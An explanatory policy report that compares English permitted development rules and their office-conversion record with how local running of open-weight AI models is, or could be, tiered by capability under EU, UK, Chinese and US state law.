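# Tiered permission-free thresholds for running capable AI models locally

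## What would a permission-free allowance for local AI be?

A permission-free allowance for local AI would be a legal rule that lets anyone run an AI model on their own machine, up to stated limits, without first asking an official. In law, an activity that a general rule permits without individual approval is allowed *as of right*. The duties could increase in steps with the model's capability. A weak model might carry no duties, a stronger one might require notifying a regulator, and the strongest might need a licence. Each value at which the duties change is a *threshold*, and the range between two thresholds is a *tier*.

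Building law has long included permission-free allowances. Homeowners in England, for example, can add a modest extension without applying for planning permission, under rules known as permitted development. Drone and radio rules contain similar allowances. Nobody has enacted such a scheme for AI models on private machines, and no published proposal appears to set one out in full. Any version for AI therefore has to be pieced together from the law of other fields and from proposals made for other purposes.

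### As of right and its alternatives

Suppose the owner of a detached house in England wants to add a single-storey room at the back. Under the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's official guidance, *Permitted development rights for householders*, the owner can build up to 4 metres beyond the original rear wall without notifying the council. Between 4 and 8 metres, the owner must notify the council, and the neighbours can object. Beyond 8 metres, the owner needs full planning permission. The American term for the same idea is as-of-right development, which the City of New York's *Glossary of Zoning Terms* defines as building that complies with the zoning rules and "does not require any discretionary action" by the city's planning bodies. Most building in the city is as-of-right.

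A legislature could treat the same room, or a model on a home computer, in several other ways.

| Legal form | The room at the back | A model on a home computer | When an official acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may extend a house | Nobody may run the model | Only to punish |
| Individual licence | The owner sends in drawings and waits for a decision | The user names the model and its purpose and waits for a decision | Beforehand, in every case |
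| Notification | The owner tells the council and builds unless it steps in | The user registers the model and runs it unless the regulator steps in | Beforehand, in the cases it picks out |
| As of right | The owner builds up to the limit and tells nobody | The user runs any model under the threshold and tells nobody | Only if someone exceeds the limit |
| Liability after harm | The owner builds anything, and pays if the works crack the neighbour's wall | The user runs anything, and pays for the damage | Afterwards, in court |

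Neither as-of-right treatment nor liability requires an owner to ask permission, but they differ when the owner exceeds a limit. An owner who builds out to 5 metres without notice has broken the as-of-right rule even if no neighbour minds, whereas pure liability applies only once the building work causes harm, such as a cracked wall. Liability also depends on tracing the harm to someone who can pay. This is a weakness for AI on personal machines, whose misuse is hard to trace, as Sokhansanj (2025) acknowledges in *Local AI Governance*.

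The forms can also apply together. A homeowner who needs no planning permission must still comply with the building regulations and the law on party walls. Similarly, a person who needs no permission to run a model would still be legally responsible for any fraud or hacking they did with it.

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes a range of regulation from outright exemption to prohibition, with permits in between. Near the exemption end are general permits, which an agency issues in advance to everyone who qualifies, so that the activity is "permitted until prohibited". Near the other end are specific permits, for which each applicant submits a file and waits, so that the activity is "prohibited until permitted". On their account, a rule that lets people go ahead without an application or notice, so long as they stay under certain thresholds, is more or less an exemption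 in practice. However, an agency can tighten a general permit or bring a particular project back under review, which it cannot do when a statute exempts the project. This difference matters for AI because the technology changes quickly. Whoever drafts an allowance has to decide how much of the user's certainty to give up so that a regulator can revise the limits.

Biber and Ruhl argue that the choice between general and specific permits depends on the risk of harm and the cost of the process. Much of that cost is fixed, so it falls hardest on small actors, and examining cases individually is worthwhile only where a single case could do a good deal of harm or good. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, infers that general permits suit activities in which many people each cause a little harm that adds up. House extensions fit that description well,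 but only some uses of local AI do. Someone who summarises letters on a laptop resembles a homeowner building a small extension, but one user of a sufficiently capable model might do serious damage alone, which is the argument for having a ceiling at all.

General permits also give an agency less information than individual applications would. A council can at least see an extension from the street without being told about it, but a model running in a spare bedroom isn't visible from outside.

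### What it takes to run a model locally

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Training sets their values, and *inference* is the arithmetic that uses them to turn a user's input into an output. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, inference happens on computers the provider controls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with local inference, which happens on the user's own phone, laptop or small server. Running a model this way, called *local deployment*, requires a copy of the weights, so the public can do it only with *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download.

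Whether a given machine can run a given model is mostly a matter of memory, and the basic sum is short:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes (GB), more than any gaming graphics card holds. *Quantisation* shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, in effect rounding it to fewer decimal places. Sokhansanj describes versions with as few as 3 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model needs 32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 500 GB at 4 bits and 2,000 GB at 16 bits.

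Those figures cover the weights alone. The research group Epoch AI also counts working memory, which holds the conversation so far, and a fixed overhead for the software. It uses 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of real 4-bit files, instead of the simple rule's 0.5. On its assumptions, the 32-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gibibytes for weights, 6.6 for working memory and 2 for overhead, a little under 25 in all (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card sold as having 24 GB, has 22.4 gibibytes available, which is slightly too little. The newer 32 GB RTX 5090, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500, has 29.8, which is enough. Epoch AI estimates that this card can run models of up to roughly 40 billion parameters. But if the 32-billion-parameter model reasons at length and produces 20,000 tokens (fragments of words), working memory grows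 to about 15 gibibytes and the model no longer fits. Most people own much less capable hardware, and according to *HARISSA* (2026), a laptop or phone can run only a small model of a few billion parameters.

A trillion-parameter model needs far more hardware. The available hardware guides are commercial and give only rough indications. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, lists the 4-bit form of Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 600 GB, and recommends more than 512 GB of ordinary memory plus at least 32 GB of graphics memory. For the later Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion parameters, Local AI Master suggests eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or four of the newer B200s. A determined hobbyist could build a workstation with more than 512 GB of ordinary memory, but a model runs considerably slower when part of it is moved out of graphics memory.

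The largest open-weight models are bigger still. Vast.ai, a hardware rental company, says on its page *Kimi K3* that the 4-bit weights of Moonshot's K3 take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which implies 2.8 trillion parameters under the memory rule. Vast.ai recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and concedes that owning one is beyond many teams. Hardly anyone can therefore run K3 at home, although anyone may download it.

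Who owns the machine matters as well as its size. A home computer belongs to the person using it, and no one else need know what is on it. A company server also belongs to its user, but that user is an organisation with staff, accounts and legal duties. With rented cloud hardware, the customer picks the model and controls the software, but someone else houses the machine and keeps the billing records. Sokhansanj observes that running open models in data centres generally takes investment and a physical presence, which make oversight easier, and that home hardware offers no similar means of oversight. Because a tenant does not fully control the hardware, it is reasonable to argue that an allowance for local deployment should exclude rented machines. The argument for including them is that a small firm may have no other way to run a large model.

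### Training, publishing and running

Running a model on a home computer involves three different acts, usually by different people, and AI law has to choose which to regulate. Planning law involves a similar choice. A planning authority regulates the owner who builds, but does not license the architect who drew the plans or the yard that sold the bricks.

A rule on training, the first stage, would reach few people, who are easy to identify, because training the most capable models still takes very large data centres. Publishing the weights is a separate decision, as Moonshot's releases show. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that the model became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October 2026, with the weights promised by 4 November. Until the weights were published, the public could use the model but nobody outside the company could run it. Publishing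 the weights lets other organisations host and modify a model, as Krywko (2026) explained about the earlier K3 in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. This decision now matters more, since Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Yet the think tank CFG notes that the decision rests solely with developers, who have no shared standards for making it.

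Running the model is the last of these acts, by far the most common, and the hardest to separate from the others. A user with an open-weight model can train it further on a particular kind of text, which is called *fine-tuning*, using a home computer or fairly cheap rented hardware. An allowance for running models would have to specify whether it also covers altering them, and whether an altered model stays in the original's tier.

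An allowance for running a model means something only if running a more capable one needs permission. The 4-metre rule is worth having because building in England otherwise requires planning permission. Biber and Ruhl define a permit as leave to do what the law would otherwise prohibit. Broadly speaking, the law does not yet prohibit people from running downloaded models at home, so a legislature that wanted the allowance would first have to require permission for models above the threshold. The requirement could fall on the user or on the developer who wants to publish such a model. If it fell on the developer, users would not have to apply for permission at any level.

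Someone who expects governments to license powerful AI would therefore see the bill as a protected zone for ordinary users, while someone content with the present position would see it as a new ceiling. Many of today's users would probably see it as a ceiling. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models themselves. Some members regarded talk of "safety" as a front for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the big companies, and predicted that removing models from trusted download sites would create a black market.

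### Why people run models locally

An allowance also needs to protect something valuable. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025), the June preprint of the same review, gives four main reasons for running a model at home or in the office: privacy, cost, independence from providers and the ability to modify the model.

Privacy matters most where confidentiality is a professional duty. A lawyer who types a client's affairs into a cloud service risks leaving a log of them there and perhaps losing legal privilege. Hospitals have similar worries about patient records. Running the model on the premises avoids sending this information to a provider, but it does not guarantee privacy. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested consumer programs for running models and found that some keep the user's prompts on the machine in readable form.

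Whether running AI locally saves money depends heavily on volume. A frontier model can cost $50 per million tokens of output, according to *HARISSA*, while a local one costs only electricity once the hardware is in place. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated that a small firm's own graphics cards break even with commercial services within one to four months at 30 million tokens a day. Few households would use nearly that many. The forum posts that Lee and colleagues collected from March 2023 to January 2025 give mixed evidence. One member had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself.

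The argument that local models give users independence is easier to accept. Providers can raise prices, change their terms or withdraw a model, while a model file on a user's own disk stays as it is. One forum member complained that unannounced updates to an online service had broken their work.

The ability to modify a model is the most contentious of the four. It lets a company adapt a model to its own documents, and a novelist remove refusals that get in the way of a horror story. It also lets anyone remove all of a model's safeguards, and CFG counts thousands of such versions on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. Some uses of modified models harm or endanger other people, and these *third-party effects* give the law its reason to set limits.

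English planning rules let people build a small rear extension without a full application because requiring one would be out of proportion to the extension's impact, and a tape measure is enough to check its size. The question is whether the law could similarly let people run AI models on their own machines without permission, up to limits that rise in steps with a model's capabilities and the possible effects of its use on others.

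## How do permitted development rules work, and what happened when they were widened?

Permitted development is planning permission that ministers grant in advance for whole kinds of work, in place of a decision by the local planning authority, usually the council. The current grant is *The Town and Country Planning (General Permitted Development) (England) Order 2015*. The practice is as old as the planning system. Northumberland County Council's *General Permitted Development Order 2015 guide* (2021) dates the first such rights to 1948, when one class covered replacing buildings destroyed in the war.

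The Order grants permission in one sentence, and nearly everything else in it is an exception, a limit or a condition. A long schedule divides development into parts, and the parts into lettered classes. Part 1 covers houses, with Class A for extensions, Class B for roof enlargements and Class E for garden buildings. Part 3 covers changes of use, such as turning an office into flats. A project must meet the rules for every class it falls under. In an example from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, a two-storey rear extension whose roof joins the main roof must meet the rules for both extensions and roof alterations. If the owner also adds a dormer window, a third set of rules applies.

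A permitted development right covers only work within its limits, and conditions govern how the owner uses the right. An extension taller than the existing house, for example, falls outside Class A. An extension within the limits must still be built with materials that look similar to those of the house.

### A rear extension, tier by tier

Class A of the Order sets tighter limits on extending a semi-detached house than the 4 and 8 metres that apply to a detached house, presumably because the neighbours are closer.

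| Single-storey extension beyond the original rear wall | What the owner must do first | What the council can consider |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 m | Nothing | Nothing, if the work stays within the rules |
| Over 3 m and up to 6 m | Notify the council and wait | Whether the plan fits the limits and, if a neighbour objects, its effect on adjoining premises |
| Over 6 m | Apply for full permission | Any relevant planning matter |

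An owner who wants a 5-metre extension sends the council a plan, a short description giving the extension's depth and height, the addresses of the adjoining premises and any fee. The council writes to the neighbours, who have at least 21 days to respond. If nobody objects, the council cannot judge the extension on its merits, though it can refuse a plan that breaks the limits or leaves out necessary information.

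If even one adjoining owner or occupier objects, the owner who wants to build needs *prior approval*, a lighter check in which the council may examine only listed effects. Here the only listed effect is on the "amenity" of adjoining premises, which broadly means how pleasant they are to live in or use. The council must consider all the adjoining premises, including those whose occupants did not object. If it does not give the owner a decision within 42 days of receiving the information, the owner may build what the plan showed.

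The depth of the extension therefore determines whether the council consults the neighbours, and the council assesses the extension further only if they object. This identifies the few cases that matter with little effort, since the person next door knows better than any official whether a new wall would darken the kitchen. It works only when the people who could be harmed already live nearby and receive a letter.

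The middle tier began as a trial that doubled the limits for three years from 30 May 2013, according to government guidance reproduced in Merton Council's *Larger Home Extensions* (2013). Ministers later extended the trial, and in May 2019 they removed its end date.

Most of the other limits also concern things a neighbour would notice. A single-storey rear extension can be no more than 4 metres high. Within 2 metres of the boundary, its eaves can be no higher than 3 metres, which protects the neighbour's light. Upper-floor windows in a side wall need obscured glass, which protects privacy. Extensions and outbuildings together can cover no more than half the land around the original house. In National Parks and conservation areas the middle tier does not apply, so an owner needs a full application for anything deeper than the first limit.

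Owners cannot avoid these limits by building in stages. The Order measures extensions from the "original" house, meaning the house as it stood on 1 July 1948 or, if it was built later, as it was first completed, so a new owner does not get a fresh allowance. Since April 2017 the Order has also expressly counted a new extension together with any earlier one it joins. If the owner of the semi-detached house builds out 3 metres this year and adds 3.5 metres later, the total is 6.5 metres, and the second stage needs a full application. A house created by converting a shop or barn under permitted development has no Class A right to extend.

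Larger works face more checks. In August 2020 ministers added Class AA, which covers up to two extra storeys on top of a house. Every owner needs prior approval, and the council considers the neighbours' amenity, the look of the building, air traffic and defence sites, and protected views. A High Court judgment reported by ICLR, a publisher of law reports, confirms that the listed matters "delimit the controls" a council can exercise. A council therefore has no power to act on a defect in a proposal if the defect is not on the list.

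### Withdrawal, certificates and enforcement

National limits don't suit every place, so the Order lets a council or a minister withdraw a right locally through an *Article 4 direction*, which can cover an area or a single project. Owners must then apply for permission in the ordinary way, but the work is not prohibited. Owners who already have prior approval keep it if they finish within three years.

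Councils find these directions hard to use. A council that withdraws a right with less than a year's notice may owe compensation to owners whose plans this disrupts. The Town and Country Planning Association (TCPA), a charity that campaigns against some of the wider rights, says in *Why deregulated office to housing conversions must end* (2026) that directions take a lot of staff time and that national policy tightly restricts them.

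Owners can find it hard to know whether they have read the rules correctly. Anyone in doubt can apply to the council for a *lawful development certificate*, which confirms that the work needs no planning application. The certificate is optional, but many people want one because a buyer's solicitor is likely to ask for proof.

An owner who builds an extension beyond the permitted limits has breached planning control but has not yet committed a crime. The council can issue an *enforcement notice*, which may require the owner to alter the extension or pull it down. Ignoring the notice is an offence. Councils rely heavily on complaints, mostly from neighbours, and do not routinely measure new extensions. They can also leave a minor breach alone.

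They also have a time limit, which in England is generally ten years. Until April 2024 the limit for building work was four years, after which an extension became lawful however large it was. Robert Fidler, a farmer in Surrey, tried to exploit the four-year rule by building a mock-Tudor house behind a wall of straw bales, which he took down in 2006. The High Court treated removing the bales as part of the building work, so the four years had not run out, and he eventually had to demolish the house. Enforcement that relies on complaints works much better for an extension that everyone can see than for something the owner has hidden.

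Permitted development can work despite mistakes because most are small and reversible. If an extension turns out to be a metre too deep, the neighbour loses some light for a few months and the builder can take the wall down.

### Building around the limits

Every fixed limit gives owners a reason to build right up to it, which economists call bunching. This does little harm if the limit is sensible. Work that meets the limits but has effects the drafters did not want is a harder problem.

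Garden buildings are the usual example. Class E covers buildings for purposes incidental to the enjoyment of the house, such as a gym or a workshop. It mainly limits their height, position and the share of the garden they cover, so a very large garden can hold a very large building. The right doesn't cover using the building as a separate home, but a shed used that way looks much like any other, and London councils have spent years looking for these "beds in sheds".

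The rules also had a gap for basements, because the Class A limits mostly apply to what stands above ground. Digging out a storey under a terraced house changes neither its height nor its depth from the rear wall, but the neighbours may face months of noise and some risk to their foundations. In a 2016 case against Camden Council in London, the High Court held that the council should have asked whether the excavation and structural work amounted to a separate engineering operation, which Class A would not cover.

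Developers can also benefit from a permitted development right without using it. A landowner who has the right to convert a barn into homes can tell the council that the conversion will go ahead if it refuses a different scheme. Planners call the conversion a *fallback*. In 2017 the Court of Appeal accepted that Tonbridge and Malling Council could take a fallback into account when it approved four new houses on the site of a barn and a bungalow. The court's reasoning was sensible, since a council ought to compare a proposal with what would realistically happen otherwise. But it means that widening a permission-free right also gives owners more leverage when they negotiate for things the right doesn't cover.

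### Offices into homes

All these rights cover modest work next to people who can object. In May 2013 the government extended the same method to a much larger change, allowing owners across most of England to turn offices into homes without the full permission required since 1948. Councils could carry out only a prior approval check, at first limited to matters such as traffic, contamination and flooding.

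Ministers wanted more housing and wanted empty offices back in use. Lord Greenhalgh, then a minister, argued in a parliamentary answer, *Business Premises* (2020), that the rights largely produced "windfall" homes that the planning system might not otherwise have delivered, without building on green fields. By then, owners had created more than 60,000 homes under change-of-use rights, according to the law firm Freeths in *Government study concludes that permitted development residential schemes create "worse quality" homes* (2020).

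A council gets 56 days to decide prior approval, the same eight weeks it normally gets for a small planning application. The deadline is shorter only for larger housing schemes, which normally allow 13 weeks. For many developers the bigger gain was probably certainty, because a council can refuse prior approval on only a few grounds.

The government's forecasts were poor. In its 2013 impact assessment, it expected about 140 applications a year across England, found no "monetised costs" and thought homes on industrial estates unlikely. *Assessing the impacts of extending permitted development rights to office-to-residential change* (Clifford, Ferm and colleagues, 2018) tested those predictions in five council areas: Camden, Croydon, Leeds, Leicester and Reading. Over four years, developers proposed 487 schemes in these five areas alone, or about 120 a year, which would have provided 8,057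 homes. They had started or finished 69% of the schemes, which accounted for 72% of the homes.

The researchers, from University College London (UCL), visited 568 buildings, including some in Glasgow, and examined 45 in detail. They found some good conversions, but also studio flats of 15 or 16 square metres, homes in the middle of industrial estates, and offices that developers had emptied of working businesses to convert them. Only 30% of the homes met the national space standard. The homes were better in Glasgow, where the same change still needed full permission. Developers had used the right heavily in all five English areas, so the findings are not typical of every council, but the forecast was still wrong.

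Developers who need full permission usually negotiate a Section 106 agreement, a legal contract that may require affordable homes or money for local services. Permitted conversions avoided this. Clifford and colleagues applied each council's own policies to the schemes and estimated a potential loss of 1,667 affordable homes and £10.8 million in payments, on top of £4.1 million in lower planning fees. Most schemes also avoided a separate charge, the Community Infrastructure Levy, because developers could claim that the offices had been partly occupied before the conversion, even though ministers had promoted the right as a use for empty buildings.

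The figure of 1,667 homes, about a fifth of all those proposed, is best read as an upper estimate. It assumes that the same schemes would have gone ahead with the full obligations attached, but some would have shrunk or never started, and developers often negotiate such obligations down. Even so, the right transferred a substantial sum from councils to property owners, and the impact assessment did not include an estimate of it.

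Ministers introduced the right as a three-year measure and made it permanent in April 2016, before these findings appeared.

### The 2020 comparison

Clifford then led a second study, this time for the government, which provides the best available evidence on how the lighter procedure affected the quality of homes. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Quality standard of homes delivered through change of use permitted development rights*, the study compared the size, amenity, location and design of homes from the two planning routes across 11 areas. The team visited 639 buildings, then analysed the plans of 240 schemes, 138 from prior approval and 102 from full permission. Local Government Lawyer's *Independent report finds homes created under PDR offer worse residential environments* gives the main results.

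| Homes in converted buildings | Permitted development | Full permission |
|---|---|---|
| Met the national space standard | 22.1% | 73.4% |
| Had windows on one side only | 72% | 29.5% |
| Were studios or had one bedroom | 68.9% | 44.1% |

Freeths reports the second space figure as 75%, a difference too small to matter. A full application made a decent size far more likely but did not guarantee it, since more than a quarter of the homes with full permission also missed the standard.

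The planning route may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contained different mixes of buildings. According to the breakdown in Freeths, former offices made up two-thirds of the permitted development schemes but only 43% of those with full permission, where former shops were more common. Deep office floors are hard to divide into flats with windows on two sides, which could explain part of the difference in daylight. Building type explains the difference in size less well, because a developer can draw larger flats in almost any building. A gap of 51 percentage points is also very large for building type alone to produce.

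The ministry emphasised other results. Its spokesperson told Inside Housing that the research had found little difference on average in appearance, energy performance or access to services. That point is fair but limited, because an office block looks much the same from the street whether or not its conversion needed full planning permission, and the harm the researchers found was mostly inside.

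Housing Today's *UCL academic says PD homes come at the cost* reports that on the day the study came out, the government published regulations extending permitted development rights further. Clifford accused ministers of acting on ideology.

### Repairs, and one reversal

Ministers also tightened the rules. From August 2020 councils had to check that the habitable rooms of converted homes would get adequate natural light. From April 2021 the Order stopped granting permission for any new home smaller than 37 square metres or below the national space standard.

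Of the two repairs, the floor area requirement is easy for anyone to check from a plan, but deciding whether light is "adequate" takes judgement, as Corner illustrates in *Bounces Properties Ltd v Secretary of State for Levelling Up*. A shop owner had commissioned a detailed technical report to support converting the shop into a flat. A planning inspector dismissed the appeal anyway because he could not be certain that the proposed windows would light every habitable room. Each addition of this kind makes the lighter check more like the full application it was meant to replace.

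In August 2021, ministers replaced the office right with a broader one for commercial buildings. They capped it at 1,500 square metres of floor space and required the building to have stood empty for three months, but removed both conditions in March 2024. The TCPA complained that letting large offices convert without a full application ignored the evidence about residents' health.

In November, the council gave prior approval for converting Griffin House, a four-storey office building in west London, into 139 rental homes, 131 of them for one person (Loc, 2026, *Hammersmith office building approved for 139-home conversion*). At the legal minimum of 37 square metres each, 139 homes need more than 5,100 square metres, over three times the old cap. The space rule now prevents 16-square-metre studios, but a developer can still fill a large building almost entirely with the smallest homes the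 law permits.

None of these changes helps people in flats finished earlier. Councils cannot order owners to enlarge flats that were lawful when completed, although they can order owners to cut back extensions. The UCL Permitted Development Converted Housing Project's *Final Research Report*, published on 28 October 2026, is about these residents' health. The TCPA, a partner in the project, reports that the researchers identified more than 77,000 converted homes, 85% of them former offices, and estimated that 289,000 people live in them.

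Those two numbers imply 3.75 people per home, which is hard to believe for homes that are mostly studios and one-bedroom flats. The TCPA's *Hot Housing* puts the number of conversions at over 119,000. Dividing 289,000 by that figure gives 2.4 people per home, close to the average English household, so the estimate of residents is probably based on the larger count.

The UCL team also surveyed 1,029 residents. Of these, 45.6% reported overheating and three in four described at least one problem with the quality of their home. The survey covered only people in permitted development housing, so it can't show how much better they would have fared in conversions with full permission. The 2020 comparison remains the stronger evidence on that question. The newer work also describes who lives in this housing, including an estimated 13,000 people whom councils have placed in temporary accommodation.

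The method suits extensions but served conversions badly because the two affect different people. A rear extension mainly affects next-door neighbours, who receive a letter and can object, whereas a badly converted office mainly affects its future tenants, who do not live there when the council decides and may have little choice about moving in. The original checks left out most of what would matter to these tenants, such as room size and light.

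Joint APPG's *Rethinking commercial to residential conversions*, an inquiry by cross-party groups in Parliament, acknowledged that the right had produced some of the worst homes its members had seen. The groups still saw potential in converting empty commercial buildings for people who need affordable housing.

Such a system needs steady upkeep. IHS, a publisher of technical standards, lists 33 legal instruments that amended the Order between 2016 and 2026, seven of them from 2020. Some made only minor consequential changes. The Order also requires a published review at least every five years, which must assess whether less regulation could achieve the same aims. This requirement covers the general articles but not the schedule that contains the limits.

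### Garden homes in California

California has used a similar method for *accessory dwelling units*, which are small second homes, such as back-garden cottages or converted garages, on a plot that already has a house. Many cities used to block them by requiring parking spaces or large plots. State laws that took effect in January 2017 relaxed those requirements and strengthened the owner's right to "ministerial" approval, in which an official checks the plans against written standards without a hearing.

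The state placed tighter limits on cities in 2020. A city now has 60 days to decide on a complete application. It must generally allow a unit of at least 800 square feet (74 square metres) and 16 feet high that stands 4 feet from the side and rear boundaries. In effect, the legislature set a minimum allowance so that cities could not use local rules to eliminate it.

Applications in Los Angeles rose from about 80 in 2016 to nearly 2,000 in the first ten months of 2017. By 2022 local governments across the state were issuing more than 20,000 permits a year. Rents had been high for years before 2017, so it is hard to explain a rise of more than twentyfold within a year of the new law without the change in procedure. That change was not the only cause, since high rents must have encouraged owners too, and later laws cut the fees on small units.

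Californian owners still need a building permit and an inspection. The law removed the city's discretion but kept the paperwork, so the units can be counted. England has no such count of extensions within the permission-free tier, because nobody has to report them. Office conversions did go through councils, but the TCPA observes that there was still no clear picture of how many existed, or where, until the UCL team assembled one 13 years after the right began.

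## What may people run at home today without permission?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately generally needs no permission in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom or China. None of them licenses home use or makes private users register the models they run. The thresholds in their AI laws apply to companies that develop models or offer them to the public. A person with the right hardware may run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 as freely as a model small enough for a phone.

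This freedom has a weaker legal basis than permitted development. In England, an order grants homeowners permission and states its limits, but most people who run AI models rely on the absence of a rule, and a legislature could introduce one.

Users are more likely to encounter a threshold in a model's licence than in a statute. Meta's licence for its Llama models lets most people use them for free, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a commercial product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Both thresholds are based on the size of a business, which has little to do with what one person could do with the model on one machine.

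### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one. Article 2 exempts private individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". Someone who runs a model at home to plan a holiday or draft a short story therefore has no duties as a deployer under the Act, however capable the model is.

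The exemption depends on the purpose, so it doesn't cover everything people do at home. A self-employed recruiter who uses a model on the family computer to screen CVs is a deployer. Deployers have few duties by default, but the Act classes screening job applicants as high-risk. Once the high-risk duties take effect, the recruiter will have to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. The recruiter still won't need permission to run the model, and the duties would be much the same with a cloud service.

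The Act's numerical thresholds apply to *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

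If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses *systemic risk*. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A provider that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the training summary. This exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Commission also interprets "open-source" strictly, so licences like Meta's, which restrict use once a product passes a certain number of users, do not qualify.

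The EU AI Act already has tiers based on a model's training compute, and the duties increase with each tier. These duties fall on the provider at every tier, so the Act treats a hobbyist running a systemic-risk model for fun the same as one running a very small one.

A user who modifies a model could in principle become a provider if the modification uses enough compute. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the user can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

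Home users are very unlikely to reach either figure. A common approximation for training compute is

training compute, in FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of text would take 6 × 32 billion × 10 million, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The lower of the two fallback thresholds, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about 17,000 times higher. If a gaming card managed 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would finish the fine-tuning in under three hours but need more than five years of continuous work to reach the threshold. A provider's duties also depend on putting the model on the market, so someone who kept the altered copy at home would not have those duties however much compute they used.

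This protects hobbyists well, but the test measures only how much computation an alteration uses, not its effect. A user can remove a model's safeguards with very little computation and stay far below the threshold.

The 2026 amendments to the Act came from the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its main aims were to postpone the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, and to reduce paperwork for smaller companies. The proposal left the exemption for personal use and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged.

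### The UK and China

The UK has no general AI statute, but people who misuse a local model are subject to ordinary laws on matters such as hacking, fraud and harassment. In its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the government also proposed making it an offence to possess an AI tool made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would cover a file on a private disk even if nobody had used it. Such a tool can be defined by its purpose, but this is much harder for a general model that can help with both legitimate security work and a cyberattack.

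China regulates generative AI mainly when someone offers it to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese firm can therefore run a model on its own server for its staff, but may have to file with the authorities if it puts the same model on a public website.

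China's line between public services and private use is easier to apply than a compute threshold, because regulators can see a public service. It also matches the harm Chinese authorities worry about most, the spread of unwelcome content to a large audience. But it offers little protection against private users who can do damage without an audience.

### Frontier laws in three American states

No US federal statute limits running AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

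California's law, SB 53, came first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. The table compares California's thresholds with the EU's.

| Threshold | Who has the duties | What the law requires |
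|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²³ FLOP | Provider of the model | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider of the model | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California, 10²⁶ FLOP | Any "frontier developer" | A transparency report for each new model, and incident reports |
| California, 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue | "Large frontier developer" | A published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk, as well as the duties above |

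New York's original bill used different criteria, including the cost of training, but the state agreed to amendments that brought the law close to California's. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold still has the basic duties.

California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. But a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, 10²⁶ operations, so the original company's compute does not count toward a hobbyist's total. The gaming card in the earlier example would take about 16,000 years to perform that many operations.

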